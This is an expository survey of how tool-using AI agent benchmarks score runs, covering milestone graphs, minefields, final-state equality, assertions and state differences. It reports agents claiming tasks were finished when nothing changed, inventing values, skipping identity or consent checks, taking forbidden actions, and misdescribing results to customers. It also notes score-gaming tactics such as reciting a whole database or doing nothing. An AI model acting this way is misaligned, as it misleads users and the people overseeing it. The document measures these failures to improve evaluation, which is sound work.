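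If the target has several rows, the scorer pairs them with the rows in the snapshot to maximize the geometric mean of the row similarities. MatchTIR solves the same kind of assignment problem for tool calls.

The veto applies only within a milestone. The scorer takes an ordinary average across milestones, so a run that sets the reminder for 3 am gets no credit for the reminder milestone but still scores 0.8. ToolRL's correctness formula deducts less for the same mistake.

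ROUGE-L can also lower a good run's score below 1. If the paraphrase above lowers only the stored-message milestone, the run scores about 0.96. This is harmless when comparing averages, but it makes a pass mark hard to set. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reused ToolSandbox's scorer but gave full marks to any run that reached the goal state without hitting a minefield. It also dropped the checks on how the agent worded its final acknowledgement.

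### Constraints that link two milestones

A single snapshot isn't enough to check a rule about how two events relate, so ToolSandbox lets one milestone refer to another.

One such measure checks whether a given database changed between two milestones. In the dentist task, the designer could require the contacts to stay unchanged between the contact search and the stored message, which would catch an agent that edited Ana's entry.

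Another measure checks that a later call uses a value from an earlier tool's output. Here, the number passed to the message tool has to be the one that the contact search returned. Run E has no search output to match, so it would presumably lose the credit for the send call as well, and its score would fall to 0.6. That is the same score as run D, in which Ana gets no text at all. Whether the equal scores are fair depends on how much the designer worries that the agent's next guess will be wrong.

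*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark of 656 cases around such links. For each action that changes something, the designer lists the facts the agent must establish first and the item each fact must concern. Reading that one charge is $49.99 does not support refunding another charge, even one for the same amount. Likewise, if a notification needs a refund's identifier, the agent must use the one that the refund call returned. The agent can work in any order that respects the dependencies, but a single missing fact fails the case, whereas in ToolSandbox it would only lower the average.

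### Minefields

Milestones can't express that something must not happen, which is the job of minefields. Designers write them in the same way, as a graph of events with similarity measures. The scorer matches them against the run just as it matches milestones and then computes

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{I}(\text{score}_{M-} = 0)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the minefield score is zero and 0 otherwise, so any minefield match reduces the score for the whole run to zero.

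Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks they have made impossible by withholding a tool. In one case, the agent needs the current time but has no tool to look it up. It has a tool that calculates the difference between two times, but any call to it would have to include an invented time. GPT-4 made one up, called the tool and scored 0.

A minefield needs at least one strict condition because similarities are graded and any similarity above zero triggers it. If it relied on ROUGE-L alone, one shared word would be enough. The designer of the dentist task also decides how serious a duplicate text is, and could make a second text to Ana a minefield, which would reduce run F's score from perfect to zero.

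### States and calls

Two of the four milestones in the message example describe stored data, and the other two describe particular tool calls. Milestone scoring is therefore partly trajectory matching, but it requires fewer calls and is less strict about their order.

Requests that change no stored data need milestones that check tool calls. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a ToolSandbox scenario in which the user asks for the current temperature. One milestone requires a call to the weather search for the user's location, and another concerns the reply.

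The benchmark mostly uses call milestones to check reads and database states to check writes. Lu and colleagues list 17 tools that have call milestones, and all 17 only look up or calculate something. The most common is the tool that returns the current time, with 296 milestones, followed by the contact search, with 168. The message tool isn't on the list, so the worked example, which requires both the call and the stored message, seems more thorough than most of the real scenarios.

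Milestones that require a specific tool call can penalise an agent for getting the right answer without that tool. Lu and colleagues write that agents may work out conversions themselves, and that the utility tools exist so that they don't have to. But 56 milestones name the unit-conversion tool, and an agent that converted the units correctly without it would presumably miss them. Milestone graphs can therefore still penalise good alternatives, as reference sequences do, though at fewer steps.

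### Calls issued at the same time

Some models can issue several calls at once, which saves time when the calls are independent, such as weather searches for two cities. Doing so is a mistake when one call depends on another. If an agent turns on cellular service and sends a text in the same step, a real phone might finish them in the right order. In ToolSandbox, parallel calls always conflict when the execution environment detects that they depend on each other, a rule Lu and colleagues call Murphy's Law.

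The scorer doesn't deduct anything for the collision, though a separate turn count measures efficiency. The agent gets an error and can try again, so it loses credit only if it fails to recover or runs out of turns. Even so, larger models scored lower than smaller ones on tasks where one tool depends on a setting that another tool changes. GPT-4 scored 69.2, against 82.6 for the older, smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude 3 Opus scored 74.5, against 84.5 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues blame dependent calls issued in parallel, which the larger models were more inclined to make.

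### Scale and early results

ToolSandbox's 1,032 scenarios appear to be 129 distinct tasks, each in eight versions that differ only in how the tools are presented. Four versions vary the number of unneeded tools added as distractions, from none to all of them. The other four make names less informative or remove parts of the documentation.

These are some of the average scores from 2024, multiplied by 100. All of the models are long out of date.

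| Model | All scenarios | Tasks needing several calls | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 80.1 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 70.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 73.9 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 49.8 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 9.5 | 76.8 |
| Gorilla OpenFunctions v2 | 25.6 | 8.2 | 69.2 |

Mistral got the best score of all 13 tested models on the impossible tasks, but it was nearly useless on tasks that needed several calls. It often wrote program code instead of calling a tool, and an agent that calls no tools can't trigger a minefield. Lu and colleagues rightly call its high score a side effect rather than an achievement. The score still counts toward the average, and impossible tasks supplied about 56% of Mistral's total points despite making up only 22% of the scenarios. Excluding them would also change the order near the top, with GPT-3.5 Turbo averaging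 about 78 and overtaking Claude 3 Opus at about 73.

The milestones are more informative when read run by run. In one run, GPT-4o spent most of its turns dealing with disabled settings and ran out before it could finish. The completed milestones show that it had solved the settings problem and requested its location, so it failed because it was too slow, which a pass/fail score would not have shown.

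### The labour of writing milestones

Two specialists wrote and checked the scenarios. One started with simple requests that needed a single call, then made them harder by leaving out information, switching off a setting or removing a tool. The other played the agent to check that the task was feasible and the milestones were correct. At least four rounds of tests with model-based agents followed. Lu and colleagues kept the number of tools small partly to make this work manageable, and they cite the effort as an obstacle to expanding the benchmark. Required intermediate steps are the hardest part, because the designer has to know the tools well enough to be sure that every good run needs those steps.

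*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of milestone graphs. A language model drafts several plans for a task from the request, the tool descriptions and information about the starting state. A program discards plans that name nonexistent tools or whose arrows form a loop, then keeps the milestones that appear in a majority of the remaining plans. The generated graphs were compared with ToolSandbox's handwritten ones: 84% of their tool operations were correct, and they covered 82% of the operations the experts had included. For minefields, the figures were 92% and 75%. Missing a quarter of the minefields is a serious gap because a single minefield decides the whole score.

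Shi and colleagues also ran ToolSandbox's original scorer on four recent models, using 509 scenarios that don't need outside web services. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest, at 78.8, and Qwen-Plus lowest, at 73.6, which is surprisingly close to GPT-4o's 73.0 from 2024. The comparison is shaky because the scenarios differ, and Shi and colleagues describe 84 of theirs as financial transactions, which ToolSandbox doesn't cover. If the comparison holds, some of the roughly 25 points the models lost may be due to the scorer's requirements for wording and lookups, not failed tasks.

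*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the milestones but drops the graph. Each milestone is a plain sentence, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and a language model judges from the log whether the agent did it. The score is the share of milestones that the judge accepts, after a majority vote over repeated judgments. These milestones are far easier to write and can be checked without access to the databases, but the scoring relies on a judge that can make mistakes instead of a fixed calculation.

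In Froger, Andrews and colleagues' *Gaia2* (2026), a Meta benchmark set on a simulated phone, human annotators still draw the graphs, but these cover only write calls, so agents can read as much as they like. The checker, described in *ARE* (2025), first requires the agent to have used each write tool exactly as often as the reference does. It then goes through the reference actions in an order that follows the arrows. For each one, it looks for a matching agent action that comes after those matched to its prerequisites. Run E would pass because the checker ignores the contact search, and run F would fail because it sent the wrong number of messages. The checker's pass-or-fail result agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. Unlike Lu and colleagues, the Gaia2 team designed their checker for training as well as testing.

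## How is the final state checked?

Gaia2's checker compares an agent's write calls with a reference, whereas a final-state check ignores the calls. Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024) made an early and explicit case for final-state checks in *WorkBench*. They objected that matching calls can fail an agent for an extra call, even if the agent noticed and corrected its own mistake.

WorkBench simulates an office worker's software. Its five databases hold 300 calendar events, 500 emails, 500 website visits, 200 customers and 300 project tasks, and the agent has 26 tools to search or change them. The benchmark's 690 tasks come from 69 templates, such as cancelling the next meeting with a named colleague, with ten tasks per template. Each template has a function that computes what the databases should contain afterwards, so nobody had to write the answers by hand. An agent passes a task if all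 five databases match the function's result at the end of the run.

The benchmark also counts runs with side effects, where the agent changed the databases in a way that doesn't match the correct outcome. A failed run that changed nothing has no side effects. GPT-4, the best agent of 2024, completed 23% of the customer-database tasks and caused side effects on 6% of them. On website analytics it completed 39% and caused side effects on 54%, often by plotting a chart for the wrong dates. All side effects count equally, however harmful, so a bad chart counts as much as an email to the wrong person.

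### Three ways to compare states

A designer who has the databases from the end of a run can check them in three ways:

- **Equality with a target.** The final state must be identical to a target state, in every table and field.
- **Assertions.** The designer lists statements about particular records, such as "the dentist reminder is set to Friday at 3 pm", and all of them must be true.
- **State difference.** A program lists every addition, deletion and change between the starting state and the final state, then compares this list with the changes the designer expected.

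If the run and the reference start from the same state, comparing all their net changes to that state gives the same verdict as comparing their final states. Comparing changes is a separate method only when the designer specifies the expected changes loosely, for example by naming fields that may vary.

Adding a seventh run to the dentist task shows the effect of this choice. In run G, the agent makes the five reference calls and then switches cellular service back off, as it was when the owner made the request. Some owners would prefer this to run A.

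The table assumes that every text to Ana has the same wording and that a failed attempt to send stores nothing. The assertions pass if the reminder has the right time and a message with the right text exists under Ana's number. The state difference must contain one changed reminder and one new message, and may contain a change to the cellular setting.

| Run | Equality | Assertions | State difference |
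|---|---|---|---|
| A (follows the reference) | pass | pass | pass |
| B (different order) | pass | pass | pass |
| C (failed send, then recovery) | pass | pass | pass |
| D (never sends) | fail | fail | fail |
| E (guesses the number) | pass | pass | pass |
| F (sends twice) | fail | pass | fail |
| G (switches service off again) | fail | pass | pass |

Strict equality fails run G because the reference happens to end with the service on. It also fails run F, where Ana gets the text twice, and treats the two deviations as equally bad. The assertions pass both runs, though the designer could catch run F by requiring exactly one new message.

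Checking the state difference produces sensible results for both runs, but only because the designer considered the cellular setting. Run G would fail if the expected changes included switching the service on. If the designer had forgotten the setting and counted every unexpected change as an error, even the reference would fail.

Run E passes every time, because a correct guess leaves the same data as a lookup.

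### Equality: τ-bench

τ-bench's score for a run is the product of two binary checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The action score $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the target. The output score $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain the required strings. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only do one, she wants the option that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The only correct write call is the return of the bottle, and the agent's replies must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

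An equality check works only if the task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote the simulated customer's instructions to rule out alternatives. If the instructions didn't name a payment method, the customer might choose a different one in each run, and the final databases would differ. To find such gaps, they ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task with a low success rate.

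Free text is harder to specify in advance. WorkBench avoids this problem by including the exact words in the request, such as asking the agent to answer a colleague's latest email with "Got it, thank you!" Real users seldom give exact wording. The owner in the dentist task leaves the wording of Ana's text to the agent, so without the table's assumption, a strict comparison would fail nearly every good run.

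Errors in the target also cause errors in the score. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. The string check is also weak because it ignores everything in the reply except the required strings. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an agent that recites the whole database passes 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks beyond those an agent passes by doing nothing.

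### Assertions: AppWorld and MultiVerse

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, with about 370,000 rows of data in 101 tables. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models on AppWorld, explains that several handwritten assertions about the final database decide whether an agent has completed a task. The test's designer only has to specify the parts of the database that matter.

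A list of assertions covers only what its designer thought of. An agent that books the right meeting and deletes an unrelated one will pass unless some assertion checks that the other meetings are still there. *Establishing Best Practices* therefore recommends that a state check also cover data the task should not change.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) checks the final state of a bakery task against 15 requirements. The agent has to add a customer's order for bread rolls and croissants to a spreadsheet, set an alarm for the preparation and text the customer. Some requirements describe the new rows, the alarm and the message. Others require that the 96 existing orders and all other spreadsheets stay unchanged, and that the agent create only one alarm and send only one message.

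MultiVerse, which simulates 35 services with 809 tools, checks these requirements in two ways. Ordinary code tests the assertions, and a language model compares the agent's changes with those of a reference solution while allowing for valid alternatives. In one successful run, the agent's changes differed from the reference in two places, either of which would have failed a strict equality check. The agent set the alarm for 3:00 instead of 3:45, which was fine because both times are before the 5:00 delivery. It also marked the deposit as "pending" instead of "yes", which the language model accepted because nothing in the task established whether the customer had paid.

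Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 97.5% of the database comparisons they audited. The judge's disagreements with the code also exposed assertions that were too strict. A review of a sample suggested that the code had wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts before Yang and colleagues corrected it.

Neither check can detect a lucky guess like the one in run E. In 100 of the MultiVerse tasks, the agent needs a detail that only the user knows. Agents passed these tasks without getting an answer from the user in 248 of 18,000 attempts (1.4%), usually because a default value happened to be right or other data suggested the right one. The tasks were designed to make guessing hard, so the default is probably right more often in ordinary use.

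### State differences: Agent-Diff

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built replicas of four workplace services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The program copies all the tables before and after each run and computes three sets:

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = T_{\text{after}} \setminus T_{\text{before}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{del}} = T_{\text{before}} \setminus T_{\text{after}}$$

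$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(x, y) \mid x \in T_{\text{before}},\; y \in T_{\text{after}},\; \text{key}(x) = \text{key}(y),\; x \neq y\}$$

The state difference $\Delta S$ consists of the added rows, the deleted rows, and the rows that kept their identifier (the primary key, written $\text{key}$) but changed in another field.

Each task's assertions apply to $\Delta S$, not to the final state itself. An assertion specifies the kind of change, the table, the conditions on the fields and the number of rows that should match. For the dentist task, a designer could write two assertions: one updated reminder with the new time, and one added message to Ana's number. A condition can require only part of a text to match, so the message might only have to contain the word "Friday".

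The task also lists the fields to ignore, such as the time of a record's last update. Every other change needs an assertion to explain it. If $A$ is the set of assertions, a run passes when

$$\text{Pass} = \text{clean} \cdot \prod_{a \in A} \text{sat}(a, \Delta S) = 1$$

Here $\text{sat}(a, \Delta S)$ is 1 if assertion $a$ holds, and $\text{clean}$ is 1 if the run contains no unexplained change. Pysklo and colleagues also report a graded score, but an unexplained change reduces that to zero too, so an agent that satisfies 8 of 10 assertions but deletes one unrelated file scores zero.

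This rule gives the designer much of the freedom of assertions without their main weakness. But it requires more care, because every unlisted harmless change causes a false rejection. Pysklo and colleagues reviewed the assertions and the ignored fields by hand for all 224 tasks.

τ-bench's published rule requires the whole final database to be identical to the target, so a run fails if the agent changes unrelated data. Agent-Diff mistakenly says that τ-bench doesn't check for such changes. The real advantage of Agent-Diff over τ-bench is that a designer can exempt a field or accept a range of values.

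### Conditions for a valid check

An agent may report success without having done the work. One agent in Agent-Diff was asked to organise files into a hub on Box. It called the wrong part of the service, got empty replies and reported that it had finished. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* begins with a similar case, in which a travel agent tells a customer that it has requested a quiet room while the booking's list of requests is still empty. A final-state check catches both, as long as the final state reflects what the agent did and nothing else.

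ThinkingBox sets four conditions for this:

1. The task has a known starting state and a defined outcome. In the quiet-room task, the list of requests starts empty and the support ticket starts open. At the end, the list must contain the preference and the ticket must be solved.
2. The agent can change records only through the tools it has been given, while the checker reads the records separately.
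3. A simulated user supplies missing details when the agent asks. Without the booking reference, the agent couldn't reach the correct state except by luck.
4. Every attempt starts in a fresh copy of the environment, so that records from an earlier attempt can't change the result.

The quiet-room test compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the target. A hash is a short code computed from the full contents, and in practice any difference in the data produces a different code. Microsoft also shows a version with assertions about the booking and the ticket. The agent must tell the customer that the room is subject to availability. No database field records whether it did, so a language model answers a single yes-or-no question about the reply.

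A failed final-state check doesn't show why the agent failed. To find the causes, Microsoft had to examine the conversations and tool calls of 12 models, each of which had attempted 507 tasks 20 times. On average, 77.5% of a model's failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. In 12.1%, the agent made a wrong change, and in 2.5%, it looked things up but never attempted the required change.

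The four conditions also assume that the tools work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 34 write tools from four benchmarks with their descriptions and confirmed seven defects. The car-rental tool in the AgentDojo benchmark repeats the end time in its confirmation message but doesn't store it, so a final-state check can't be used to verify that the agent booked the car until the right time. MedAgentBench, a simulation of medical records, reports to the agent that each write has succeeded, although no code performs it. Because no record changes, its grader relies on the agent's request instead.

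These defects don't necessarily distort published scores. For example, two of the seven are in τ²-bench, but none of its reference solutions reaches either one. Still, a defect in a tool affects every run that reaches it, and repeating the test won't reveal it.

### WorkBench two years later

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, June 2026) tested 24 models on a corrected version of the WorkBench benchmark. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks, compared with 43% for GPT-4 in 2024. Side effects fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%.

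Some of this improvement comes from changes to the test. When Styles and Miller scored GPT-4 on both versions, allowing it the same retries each time, it rose from 49% to 57%. The model was the same, so the eight points come from the corrections to the benchmark. These are some of the faults they fixed:

- In 56 tasks that asked for a chart from some date onwards, the answer key ended the chart on the last day with data. An agent that ended it on the current day drew the same chart and failed, because the file's name contained the end date.
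- Ten tasks showed the agent an email with line breaks written as code. An agent that copied the text faithfully stored the code and failed.
- Some prompts said "more than" when the answer key had used "less than".
- In one task, the agent had to find the person with the fewest overdue tasks, but the answer key left out everyone who had none.
- One task asked the agent to push back a meeting so far that it would end at 18:30, although the agent's instructions forbade meetings after 6 pm. An agent that correctly refused failed.

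The chart fault is typical of strict equality, because the comparison included a file name that no user would care about. The other faults would have undermined any kind of check, because the designers had the wrong answer or asked the wrong question.

The call format also changed. In 2024, the agent had to write each call as text in a set format, and format mistakes were GPT-4's most common error. The newer test uses the structured calls that model providers now support, which removes this error. GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored only 31.3% on the corrected version with structured calls, so the repairs and the new format can't explain most of the gap between it and the best models. Styles and Miller point out that the tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

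Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of the tasks and caused side effects on 1.9%, so in about four in five of its failures, it changed something it shouldn't have. For GPT-4 in 2024, the share was less than half. These figures don't fit Styles and Miller's claim that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Claude Fable 5 does far less damage overall because it fails so rarely. But when it does fail, it is more likely to have acted wrongly than to have done nothing, probably because agents no longer make the formatting errors that used to stop them from acting.

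### Tasks that change nothing

In 122 of WorkBench's 690 tasks, or 18%, the correct final state is the starting state. One task asks the agent to schedule a meeting with a colleague if the two haven't met in the last seven days. They have met, so the agent should check the calendar and change nothing. An agent that never opens the calendar also passes, because it leaves the data in the same state.

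The effect on weak models is large. These are the 2024 results for three agents with access to all the tools:

| Model | All tasks | Tasks needing no change | Tasks needing a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 75% | 36% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 71% | 14% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% | 77% | 2% |

Mixtral did slightly better than GPT-4 on the tasks that need no change, and these tasks accounted for about nine in ten of Mixtral's passes. Under WorkBench's rule, an agent that ended every task without calling a tool would score 17.7%, which is higher than Mixtral's score.

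On these tasks, the check still catches agents that act when they shouldn't. In one of the 2026 runs, the user wanted a meeting with a colleague if the colleague had overdue tasks. Two tasks were due that day, so none was overdue yet, but the agent booked the meeting and failed. The check can't detect when an agent does nothing for the wrong reason. Asked to cancel Tuesday's meetings, GPT-4 once searched the wrong Tuesday, found none and stopped. It failed because there was a meeting on the right Tuesday, but it would have passed if that day had been empty too.

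Refusals cause the same problem on τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent that does nothing scores 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results on the same 50 tasks for 14 models, all since superseded. At least seven scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30%, o3 at 20% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. GPT-5 passed 15 tasks, while doing nothing would have passed 19. So unless some of its runs broke down, GPT-5 made unwanted changes in at least four tasks that it could have passed by leaving the database alone.

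High scores are ambiguous as well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, or 27 tasks. It could have completed as few as 8 of the 31 tasks that need a change, if it passed all 19 that need none, or as many as 27, if it passed none of those 19. Separate figures for the two groups, like those in the WorkBench table, would show how many of the 31 it completed.

Requests for information are harder still to check, because answering them correctly doesn't change the database. WorkBench leaves them out and acknowledges that its method can't grade them. τ-bench's string check partly covers them. For 161 of its 396 public tasks, MultiVerse has a language model compare the agent's final message with a reference answer.

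A designer can also write tasks so that the right decision always changes the state. One WorkBench task is to schedule an urgent meeting if website traffic has fallen by more than 10%, and otherwise to send an email saying that traffic was stable. An agent that does nothing fails in either case. In MultiVerse, the reference solution changes data in all but seven of the public tasks.

The same method can test whether an agent has read something if a write depends on what the agent finds there and the answer is hard to guess. One Agent-Diff task tells the agent to find a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, read it, and add the tag "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. An agent could safely assume that it does and add the tag without opening the file.

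## Which steps may be reordered or skipped, and which criterion can tell?

Exact matching rejects both an agent that tags the Argentina file without opening it and an agent that makes all the right calls in an unusual order. A final-state check accepts both, so neither criterion distinguishes a skipped step from a reordered one.

### The 20 valid orders

Of the 5! = 120 possible orders of the dentist task's five calls, 20 put the reminder search (call 1) before the change (call 2), and the contact search (call 3) and the service switch (call 4) before the text (call 5). To count them, first choose two of the five positions for calls 1 and 2. There are 10 ways to do so, and call 1 must take the earlier position. Call 5 takes the last of the three remaining positions, which leaves two ways to place calls 3 and 4:

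$$\binom{5}{2} \times 2 = 20$$

If the agent must also move the reminder before telling Ana, call 5 must come last, and the other four calls can go in 4!/2 = 12 orders. Run B, which makes the calls in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, is valid with or without this requirement.

Exact and in-order matching accept only the reference's own order, while any-order matching accepts all 120 orders. In half of these, the agent tries to send the text while the service is still off, so the call fails and Ana gets nothing, but the failed call is still recorded and matches the reference. A designer can avoid this by counting only successful calls. This rules out impossible orders, because the phone can't change a reminder without a valid identifier or send a text without service. Each of these rules halves the number of orders, leaving 30. In 20 of them, the agent looks up Ana's number before texting her, but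 in the other 10 it texts a guessed number and looks her up afterwards.

A final-state check accepts the same 30 orders, as long as the guesses are right.

A milestone graph can accept exactly the 20 valid orders. Suppose it has four milestones: reminder moved, Ana looked up, service on, and message stored. (This leaves out the earlier graph's separate milestone for the send call.) Arrows lead from the lookup and the service to the message. The last milestone has to require a message that wasn't there when the agent looked Ana up. If it only requires the message to exist, the 10 bad orders get full marks too, because a message sent too early is still in the database after a late lookup, and ToolSandbox's scorer picks the best snapshot that respects the arrows.

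| Criterion | Orders accepted, out of 120 | Run B (different order) | Run E (guesses the number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Any-order match, successful calls only | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Milestone graph | 20 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Final-state check | 30 | pass | pass |

Calls 3 and 4 don't depend on each other, so an agent could issue them at the same time. In ToolSandbox, though, issuing calls 4 and 5 at the same time would cause an error.

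*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited τ-bench's reference sequences and added valid alternatives. In one retail task, a customer wants to cancel two orders, and *SABER* added the reverse of the reference sequence. This should have been unnecessary, because τ-bench compares final databases and the reverse sequence should already have passed. Some other additions matter more because they change the stored data. One task now allows a different reason for a cancellation, and another allows three free bags where the reference had none. An equality check can reject these choices even though the customer would be satisfied.

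### Steps that leave no trace

Run E misses one of the four milestones because it skips the contact search, but it leaves the same data as run A. Asking for confirmation and verifying a customer's identity don't normally change the data either, so a final-state check can't show whether the agent skipped them.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for runs like E in a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a reservation and says they made it this morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. If the customer is telling the truth, an agent that takes their word leaves the database in the same state as one that checks the booking date.

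To detect such runs, the researchers used an existing tool that turns a written policy into guard functions, which are short programs that check whether a write call is allowed. The guard for cancellations, for example, fetches the reservation and checks when the customer booked it. For every write call in a run, the detector replays the guard and records what information the guard looks up. It then searches the earlier part of the run for the same lookup or another that returns the same information. If it finds none, the call is a near-miss. Six models attempted each of the 50 tasks four times. Depending on the model, 8–17% of the successful runs with write calls contained a near-miss.

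*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies a similar test to individual calls. In a plain agent's passing runs, 25.4% of the write calls on airline tasks lacked at least one required lookup, compared with 47.6% on retail tasks and none on telecom tasks. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the near-miss rates, because one run can contain several write calls, but they suggest that the problem depends heavily on the domain.

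Skipped identity checks appear to be rarer. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used language models to extract rules from the agents' instructions and check 424 τ²-bench runs against them. They found seven cases in which o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity, and none for the other two models.

The best recent evidence comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), which tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases. In each case the agent helps a patient get care, for instance by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker and ordering it. The cases are based on real ones that professional patient advocates had reviewed. Each time the agent acts, a fixed program checks whether it has the necessary permission, whether it has confirmed the facts it relies on, and whether the action is prohibited.

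Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one of these rules. The agent lacked a necessary permission in 164 of these runs, acted or wrote without the required evidence in 126, and did something forbidden in 88. Some runs had more than one kind of fault. Most permission failures concerned the patient's consent. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Reached all outcomes | Also followed all rules | Successes that broke a rule |
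|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 scores about 16 points higher than Grok 4.6 when only outcomes count, but they tie when following the rules also counts. With only 47 cases, the differences among the top six models on the stricter measure aren't statistically significant. The gap between the two measures is less likely to be due to chance, because both come from the same runs.

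### Corrupt success on τ-bench

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use "corrupt success" for a run that passes a benchmark's own check but violates the proper procedure on the way. They define a violation broadly. A passing run has to meet six further conditions, and failing any one of them disqualifies it:

- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions followed the company's rules.
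- **Policy faithfulness:** the agent described those rules correctly.
- **Execution consistency:** the agent's claims about what it had done matched its tool calls.
- **Data faithfulness:** the agent reported the tools' replies correctly.
- **Intent adherence:** the agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
- **Question fulfilment:** the agent answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

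They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all since superseded, with four attempts at each task. A language model judged the six conditions.

| Model | Domain | τ-bench success | After the six checks | Passes disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
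| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks reverse a ranking. Mistral beats Kimi on the retail tasks under τ-bench's rule, but falls well behind it when procedure counts.

These percentages don't measure how often agents skip steps, because most of the violations concern what the agent said. On the airline tasks, policy compliance failures make up 35% of GPT-5's errors, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's, and this category covers forbidden actions as well as missing checks. In one disqualified run, Kimi booked the right flight and left the database correct, but told the customer the flight left at 5 pm when it left at 11 pm.

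An agent can also make a required lookup and ignore the result. In one case, a customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as regular, but then handed the conversation to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. It would still have earned a milestone for the lookup.

The figures are only as reliable as the judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the tested models and so assessed its own runs. Cao and colleagues confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen judgments (89.3%). They also read all 131 disqualified airline runs and agreed with the judge on 94–95% of them, depending on the model. That second review can reveal false alarms but not missed violations, because it covers only runs the judge had disqualified.

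There is some evidence that judges miss violations. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had people label 120 τ²-bench runs, and in 11 of them the agent had made a write that the policy forbade. A language-model judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on its setup, and giving it the policy document didn't help. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. Cao and colleagues' judge probably missed fewer violations, because it answered specific questions and knew the expected outcome, whereas Im's gave one verdict on each conversation.

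### Do errors in lookups matter less?

Cuadron and colleagues asked whether mistakes in write calls and read calls are equally likely to make an agent fail. For each τ-bench run, they took the absolute difference between the number of write calls in the run and in the reference, then did the same for read calls. By this measure, run B has no deviations, run E has one read deviation and run F, which sends the text twice, has one write deviation.

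They then fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_w d_w + \beta_r d_r$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, and $d_w$ and $d_r$ are the numbers of write and read deviations. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Each additional write deviation multiplies the odds by the odds ratio $e^{\beta_w}$, and each additional read deviation multiplies them by $e^{\beta_r}$.

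| Model | Retail, write | Retail, read | Airline, write | Airline, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Suppose a run would otherwise have an 80% chance of success. For GPT-5 on the retail tasks, one write deviation lowers that chance to 58%, while one read deviation makes almost no difference. For Claude on the airline tasks, one write deviation lowers it to 14% and one read deviation lowers it to 76%. All six write effects are statistically significant, but only three of the read effects are.

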